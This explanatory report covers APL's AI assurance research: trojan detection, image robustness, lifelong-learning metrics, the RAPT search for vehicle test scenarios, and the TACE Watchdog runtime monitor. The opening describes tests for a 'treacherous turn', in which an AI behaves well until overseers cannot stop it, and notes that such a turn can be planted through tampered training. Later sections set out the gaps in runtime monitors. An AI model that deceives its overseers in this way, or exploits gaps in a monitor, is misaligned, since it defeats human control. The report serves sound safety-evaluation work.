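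The evaluators also looked for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until its overseers can no longer stop it. They set up simple environments whose rewards favored such a turn. None emerged from ordinary training, but they could easily plant one by tampering with the training. That none emerged naturally is weak evidence about today's agents, which are far more capable than the small networks they tested.

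The program's last rounds date from late 2024, and its largest models had 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). Reese and colleagues list larger models, reasoning models and agents built on language models among the areas that still need work. APL presents this work as part of its job. Its research web page, *Robust and Resilient Artificial Intelligence*, includes trojan detection and removal and describes the evaluation of generative AI as a separate research topic. The laboratory's main web page on AI adds agentic AI to the techniques it uses. Neither page gives a test result for a language model or an agent, so neither is evidence about a particular system.

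### Weather, blur and new cameras

Models also fail when nobody is attacking them. In *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) examined research published between 2012 and mid-2021 on how well models cope with natural changes to images. Nathan Drenkow works at APL and in the university's computer science department, where his co-authors are based. The review found that researchers had paid far less attention to natural changes than to attacks, although both reduced performance by similar amounts. Accuracy often fell by as much as 30 to 40 percent.

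The review describes an image as the product of several steps. Objects appear in a scene under certain weather and lighting, a sensor captures the scene, and software may compress or restyle the picture. Conditions at each step can be common or rare, and a robustness test measures how a model performs under the rare ones, such as heavy fog, a noisy sensor or severe compression.

Drenkow and colleagues distinguish such rare conditions from a distribution shift, in which the conditions themselves change. Snow in Florida is rare but was always possible. Moving a system that reads street signs to another country is a shift, because the signs and their surroundings are different. The distinction is useful for an assurance case because developers should have planned for rare weather within the system's scope, whereas a move abroad needs a new scope and new evidence.

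Rare conditions barely affect an average score. A detector that finds 95 percent of vehicles in clear weather and 55 percent in fog still scores 94.6 percent overall if 1 percent of the images are foggy. Testers therefore add foggy images with the same mix of vehicles and score them separately, which here shows a loss of 40 percentage points, or 42 percent of the clear-weather score. The loss alone can also mislead, because a second detector that falls from 60 to 55 percent loses only 5 points but is no better in fog than the first.

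A model that is robust to one kind of image change may not be robust to another, because different changes destroy different information. A model trained on blurred images, for example, can learn to rely more on a vehicle's outline than on its fine texture. That may not help in fog, which also weakens the outline, or with a new camera that renders colors differently.

In one round, the IARPA evaluators tested traffic-sign models that developers had trained, to varying degrees, against faint disturbances spread over a whole image. A specially designed patch, 48 pixels wide in the corner of a 256-pixel image, still fooled the models consistently. Black patches and patches of random noise in the same place had no effect, so the designed patch did not work simply by covering part of the picture.

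One of the seed projects at Johns Hopkins's Institute for Assured Autonomy also dealt with patches, as well as partly hidden objects. Philippe Burlina of APL led it with Yinzhi Cao and Alan Yuille of the university. LaPointe and colleagues say it aimed to make vision models more resilient to such attacks in the physical world, but they report no results.

### A later experiment on satellite images

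An experiment in the IARPA report uses the same approach as the 2021 review. Drenkow was on APL's evaluation team, though the report does not credit the experiment to a particular group. The evaluators trained an image model on a public collection of more than a million satellite images, in about 60 categories such as airports and hospitals. The model put 67 percent of the images in the right category. The evaluators then checked whether its errors depended on cloud cover, month, hour or location.

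For each category, they split the images into two groups, such as those from a certain hour and all the others. With error rates *p* and *p′* in groups of *n* and *n′* images, and an error rate of *p\** in the two groups together, they calculated:

z = (p − p′) / √[p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′)]

A z value far from zero means chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Suppose a model gets 80 of 200 morning images wrong (40 percent) and 240 of 800 other images wrong (30 percent). The combined error rate is 32 percent and z is about 2.7, which would be unusual if time of day had no effect. With a tenth as many images and the same error rates, z is about 0.9.

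For military facilities, the evaluators found a z-score of −14.3 for images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 and −15.5 for locations between 30 and 60 degrees east, with fewer errors at those locations than elsewhere. Both values are much too far from zero to attribute to chance, even though the evaluators tried many time windows and longitude bands and kept the most extreme result of each kind.

But z grows with the number of images, so a large collection can produce a huge value from a modest difference. A program would need the error rates to judge whether a weakness matters. The method also assumes that hour, month, cloud and location are independent of one another. Many imaging satellites pass over every place at about the same local time, so if the collection records universal time, the hour depends partly on the longitude. The two results for military facilities could then be partly the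 same finding.

An experiment of this kind helps testers decide which conditions to examine next. A follow-up test with enough images from the suspect conditions could support a claim such as "accuracy falls by no more than 5 points in light haze with this camera", but not an unqualified claim that the model is "robust".

### Models that keep learning

Most models stop learning before release, but a continual, or lifelong, learner keeps adapting to new tasks and may forget old ones in the process. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023), a paper APL researchers worked on, argues that one score can't capture this behavior and that the field has no universally accepted measures. It proposes a suite of measures and applies it to five systems in different environments. *Design Principles for Lifelong Learning AI Accelerators* (2023) describes the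 kinds of measures in use: how much performance on old tasks drops after each new one, how long a system takes to recover after a change of task, and whether earlier knowledge speeds up later learning.

The arithmetic is easiest to see in two measures that David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato published in 2017. They are not APL's own formulas, but *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) includes them among the most popular in the field. Let *R(i, j)* be the score on task *j* after the model has learned tasks 1 to *i*, let *b(j)* be its score on task *j* before any training, and let *T* be the number of tasks. Then:

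Backward transfer = the average of R(T, j) − R(j, j) over tasks 1 to T − 1

Forward transfer = the average of R(j − 1, j) − b(j) over tasks 2 to T

Backward transfer measures retention. It subtracts the model's score just after learning each old task from its final score on that task, so a negative number means forgetting. Forward transfer measures how well the model does on a task it has not yet been trained on, compared with an untrained model.

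Take an invented model that sorts vehicles into five types, so that guessing is right 20 percent of the time. It learns from summer images, then snow, then desert:

| Stage | Summer score | Snow score | Desert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| After summer | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| After snow | 78 | 88 | 46 |
| After desert | 72 | 80 | 86 |

The summer score ends 18 points below its starting level of 90, and the snow score ends 8 points below 88:

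Backward transfer = [(72 − 90) + (80 − 88)] / 2 = −13

Just before the model studied snow it scored 40 on it, and just before it studied desert it scored 46:

Forward transfer = [(40 − 20) + (46 − 20)] / 2 = +23

The model lost 13 points on average, but 18 in summer. Forward transfer was positive on average, but learning about snow lowered the desert score from 50 to 46. Neither average means much without the scores themselves, because a model that learned nothing would also show no forgetting.

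*Social World Model for Lifelong Social Intelligence* (June 2026), which is not APL work, shows the same trade-off in current systems. The paper's system kept an 83 percent pass rate on the easiest tasks through repeated learning cycles. Google's Gemini did better on the harder tasks, but its pass rate on the easiest fell from 50 to 17 percent. A buyer who looked only at the harder tasks would have preferred Gemini and missed the drop.

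Organizations that never use a continual learner face a similar problem whenever they replace a model with a new version. One project at the Institute for Assured Autonomy, led by Marin Kobilarov of the engineering school and Paul Stankiewicz of APL, set out to test successive versions of autonomy software for new failures and to check that what used to work still did. Another, whose leaders included Aurora Schmidt of APL, aimed to combine continually learning networks with models of physics and formal proofs of safety. LaPointe and colleagues give the goals of both projects but no findings.

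Retention scores can support a claim that a model kept a stated level of performance on listed tasks after a particular sequence of lessons. They can't show how the next lesson will affect the model, and the same lessons in a different order might give different scores. Each update is a form of retraining, so the updated model needs new trials. A team can keep the approved version in service while a copy learns, and test the copy before switching to it, but the version in use will always be somewhat behind the copy.

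## Testing autonomous vehicles and limiting them in operation

A strong tide, a narrow gap and a half-empty battery can together leave an underwater vehicle unable to return, even if each of its parts has passed its own tests and the vehicle detects every obstacle and plans sensible routes.

Testers can't try every combination of conditions a vehicle might meet. One APL study varied 18 features of an underwater mission, such as the start time and the positions of obstacles. Testing every combination of just three values for each feature would take 3^18, or about 387 million, simulated missions. At a minute each on one computer, they would run for more than 700 years. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that the performance of AI components is unknown in scenarios nobody has tested.

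Engineers also can't write down the correct response to every situation, as they could for a simpler machine. Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues explain in *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (2015) that an autonomous system works out its responses during the mission, while other people and machines react to what it does. The APL team would therefore judge the system by how its actions affect the mission's goals and constraints.

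### Searching for tipping points

APL built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) to help test ranges choose which scenarios to run. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes how RAPT looks for "performance boundaries", places where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in the result. For example, moving an obstacle a few meters might turn a successful mission into a collision. Scenarios far from any boundary are less informative, because the vehicle almost always succeeds or almost always fails in them.

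The fullest account of the method is a doctoral dissertation by the tool's lead algorithm developer, Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*. The search has five steps:

1. Testers list what can vary and how to score the vehicle. The underwater vehicle had one score for completing its mission and one for staying safe, which gave four possible outcomes.
2. The tool simulates a first batch of random scenarios and scores them.
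3. It fits a statistical model to the scores.
4. It uses the model to rank new candidate scenarios, simulates the most promising ones, and returns to step 3 until it has used up its allotted runs.
5. It groups the results by outcome and pairs scenarios that are close together but ended differently. Each close pair marks a boundary.

None of this requires access to the vehicle's code, which is useful when a contractor keeps the code secret.

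One version of the ranking in step 4 looks at the nearest scenarios that the tool has already run:

Information = (disagreement among neighbors)^g × (average distance to them)^v

Disagreement is the share of pairs of neighbors that had different outcomes, and *g* and *v* are adjustable weights. With both weights set to 1, three invented candidates would rank like this:

| Candidate | Four nearest results | Disagreement | Average distance | Information |
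|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 successes, 2 failures | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| B | 3 successes, 1 failure | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| C | 4 successes | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The tool would run B first. A is probably closer to a boundary, but the tool has already explored that area more thoroughly. C comes last even though it is the farthest from anything tested, so the search could miss a small pocket of failures surrounded by successes. Spreading some of the runs evenly over all the possibilities reduces this risk. For a 2017 field test, APL used 30,000 of its 150,000 simulations for this kind of broad search.

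### Comparison with even coverage

On a mathematical test function with three inputs and known boundaries, the adaptive search needed 12,100 samples to cover 90 percent of the boundaries, compared with 26,200 when the samples were spread evenly.

Mullins then submitted a million simulated underwater missions with each method. Of these, 883,000 adaptive runs and 850,000 evenly spread runs were valid. The vehicle had to visit three areas in order, surface to transmit data during a set period, avoid obstacles and a no-go area, and return to a recovery point. The adaptive search found more of the rare outcomes. The most common boundary's share of the samples fell by 20 percent, and the shares of the others grew by at least half.

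However, the adaptive scenarios were only about 10 percent closer to a boundary on average. Nobody knew where all the boundaries were, so the experiment couldn't show how many each method had missed.

In one pair of nearly identical missions, the vehicle got stuck behind a barrier and eventually left to transmit its data. In the first mission, it got home safely but did not finish its tasks. In the second, a shorter transmission period made it leave the barrier earlier, which saved enough fuel to finish. It then became trapped near the no-go area and had to cross it to get home. Testing the sonar or the route planner alone would not have revealed that a shorter transmission period could lead the vehicle to finish its tasks but enter the no-go area.

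APL also wrote the vehicle's navigation software, using hand-written rules, and deliberately made it choose poorly so that the search would have boundaries to find. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about how well the search works on a contractor's finished product or on software that learned its behavior from data.

### Taking the scenarios to sea

In November 2017 the team tested its predictions with a 60-pound underwater vehicle at the Navy's range in Keyport, Washington. The team had only 24 runs, so it chose five pairs of scenarios on opposite sides of a boundary. Before the tests, it simulated 2,000 small variations of each scenario to see what else the vehicle might do.

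The tide data in the simulator turned out to have almost no relation to the real currents. The vehicle's speed was wrong too, although Mullins describes it as faster than simulated in one passage and slower in another. The results were mixed:

| Behavior at the boundary | Result in the water |
|---|---|
| Entering a no-go area near a waypoint | Matched the simulation |
| Abandoning a waypoint | Appeared as predicted, but the rest of the route differed |
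| Leaving early to transmit data | Appeared after testers changed the transmission period |
| Going back to finish the mission | Appeared after testers reduced the starting battery level, but the vehicle turned home earlier than predicted |
| Transmitting before visiting the mission areas | Matched in a single run of the pair, before unsafe weather stopped the tests |

The team had planned for adjusted scenarios before the trials, so the adjustments were not simply a way to force a match. Still, only two of the five pairs matched without changes or differences. The simulator predicted the kinds of behavior better than their exact timing. An assurance case could use these results to show that the vehicle sometimes abandons a waypoint, but not to state the exact battery level at which it turns for home.

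The search also can't be used to estimate the vehicle's failure rate. The vehicle broke a safety rule in 57 percent of the simulated missions for Keyport, but the tool had deliberately looked for difficult scenarios.

### Comparing software versions

*Identifying Performance Regression Conditions for Testing & Evaluation of Autonomous Systems* (Stankiewicz and Kobilarov, 2021) describes a way to find the scenarios in which a new software version does worse than the old one. The paper is by the leaders of the Institute for Assured Autonomy's project on successive software versions.

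The simplest way to compare the old and new versions is to run both on the same scenarios, but an adaptive search chooses different scenarios for each version. The researchers therefore fit one statistical model to the old version's results and another to the new version's. Each model predicts how its version would have scored on the other's scenarios. The researchers then subtract the old scores from the new ones and group the scenarios where performance fell.

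Suppose the old version scored 0.90 in a strong tide and the model predicts 0.60 for the new one, with a likely range of 0.50 to 0.95. The best estimate is a loss of 0.30, but the new version might be slightly better. If the top of the range were 0.70, testers would have good reason to expect a loss of at least 0.20. Either way, the new score is a prediction, so testers should run the new version in a strong tide before rejecting it.

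### A watchdog for flight tests

Once testers know where a vehicle tends to fail, Scheidt and colleagues want them to test the real vehicle close to those points. An aircraft tested this way needs protection against a bad decision in flight. APL's system for this, Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex, Interactive Environments (TACE), uses runtime assurance, in which a separate monitor watches a system in operation and takes over if that system breaks a preset limit.

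TACE's monitor, the Watchdog, sits between the autonomy software, which chooses where to fly, and the autopilot, which controls the aircraft. According to *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018), the test director sets the limits and the response to each breach before the flight. The limits can cover the edges of the test range, no-go zones, distance from other aircraft, bank angle and loss of the radio link. If the aircraft breaks a limit, the Watchdog cuts off the autonomy software and sends its own commands to the autopilot. A human operator can also take control through the aircraft's normal radio link.

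For tests at Edwards Air Force Base in California, the team put the Watchdog and the autonomy software on separate processors, so that a malfunction in the autonomy software would not disable the Watchdog.

Lowman and Van Besien (2017), in *Exploring Novel Approaches to the TACE Watchdog*, follow a breach through an experimental version of the Watchdog in simulation. The aircraft's position is *x* and *y*, measured from the center of a rectangular range:

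1. During normal testing, the autonomy software is on. A path planner and an obstacle-avoidance program are both off.
2. The aircraft leaves the range, which means that |x| ≥ x_box or |y| ≥ y_box.
3. The Watchdog switches the autonomy software off and the path planner on. The planner flies the aircraft towards the center.
4. Once |x| < x_box and |y| < y_box, the Watchdog switches the planner off, and the aircraft briefly loiters.
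5. The Watchdog switches the autonomy software back on, and the test continues. In live tests, the test director decides when to resume.

In this example the Watchdog acts only after the aircraft has crossed the line, so the line has to be some distance inside the real edge of the range. The experimental version checked the aircraft's state once a second. If an aircraft flies straight at the edge at 20 meters per second, it can travel 20 meters past the line before the next check. At a bank angle of 30 degrees, its turning radius is:

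r = v² / (g tan 30°) = 400 / (9.81 × 0.577) ≈ 71 meters

Here *v* is speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The aircraft could therefore go about 91 meters past the line before it stopped moving outward. Wind or a delay in starting the turn could increase that distance.

The Watchdog's own rules can also be wrong. In early testing, a simulated aircraft was left adrift because none of the Watchdog's defined states applied. Lowman and Van Besien do not give the cause, but the simple example above has a similar gap. If the aircraft had returned to the range and moved clear of traffic, but its path planner and obstacle-avoidance program were both on, it would match none of the listed states. Lowman and Van Besien proposed using formal mathematical proofs to check that at least one state always applies. In a separate stress test, one simulated aircraft chased another repeatedly in and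 out of the range.

### Mixing live and simulated vehicles

TACE can also add simulated vehicles to a real flight. It sends the autonomy software artificial sensor data, so the software responds as if the vehicles were there. People control some of the simulated vehicles and computers control the rest. Testers can stage a near-collision without risking a second aircraft. But the artificial data bypasses the real sensor, so testers can't use a simulated truck to find out whether the aircraft's camera would recognize a real one in fog.

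In one test at Edwards, two small Lynx drones searched for a simulated ground vehicle. One found the vehicle and sent its position to the other, which flew over and came too close to the first. The Watchdog ended the search and sent the drones to different loiter points. SAE's *Air Force tests fully autonomous UAS control system* (2018) reports that the first flight tests at Edwards lasted three days and included redirecting a Lynx as it approached a virtual border.

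Lutz and colleagues describe ten test scenarios at Edwards as successful but give no count of late interventions or false alarms. The flights show that the Watchdog can take control of a real aircraft, but not how reliably. In July 2019 engineers also flew TACE on a jet-powered drone, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *TACE lays down foundation for future UAV test safety* (2019).

In August 2023 Johns Hopkins APL announced that it was supplying TACE to Autonomy Prime, a program run by AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation arm. The program aims to test companies' aircraft autonomy quickly and cheaply. APL's project page, *Runtime Safety Assurance for AFWERX Autonomy Prime*, says TACE will provide the Watchdog and the simulated surroundings for the program's test aircraft. Neither the announcement nor the project page gives flight results, so they are evidence that the Air Force wanted to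 use TACE but don't show how well it worked.

### What a monitor can't catch

A monitor enforces only the limits that somebody wrote down. If the test director forgets to mark a radio mast as a no-go zone, the Watchdog will not steer the aircraft away from it.

A monitor also depends on accurate measurements. In some of Mullins's simulations, the underwater vehicle entered no-go areas because its estimate of its own position was wrong. A monitor relying on the same estimate would have missed the breach, even if it ran on a separate processor. An independent position sensor would help, but it would add weight and use more power.

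The monitor also needs a safe place to send the vehicle. This is fairly easy on a test range, where staff control the airspace and can choose a loiter point in advance. In combat, an aircraft circling a fixed point could be an easy target, and flying home might mean crossing enemy defenses. Lutz and colleagues see TACE as a foundation for safety systems on fielded military vehicles, but their range tests do not show that a vehicle would have a suitable fallback in combat.

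A vehicle can stay within its limits without being useful, as when a drone circles its loiter point all day and finds no targets. During the "maintain assurance" phase, a program would therefore need to record how often the monitor takes over and how many missions the vehicle completes. Frequent takeovers could mean that the autonomy software is poor or that the limits are too tight, and the team would have to examine individual flights to tell which.
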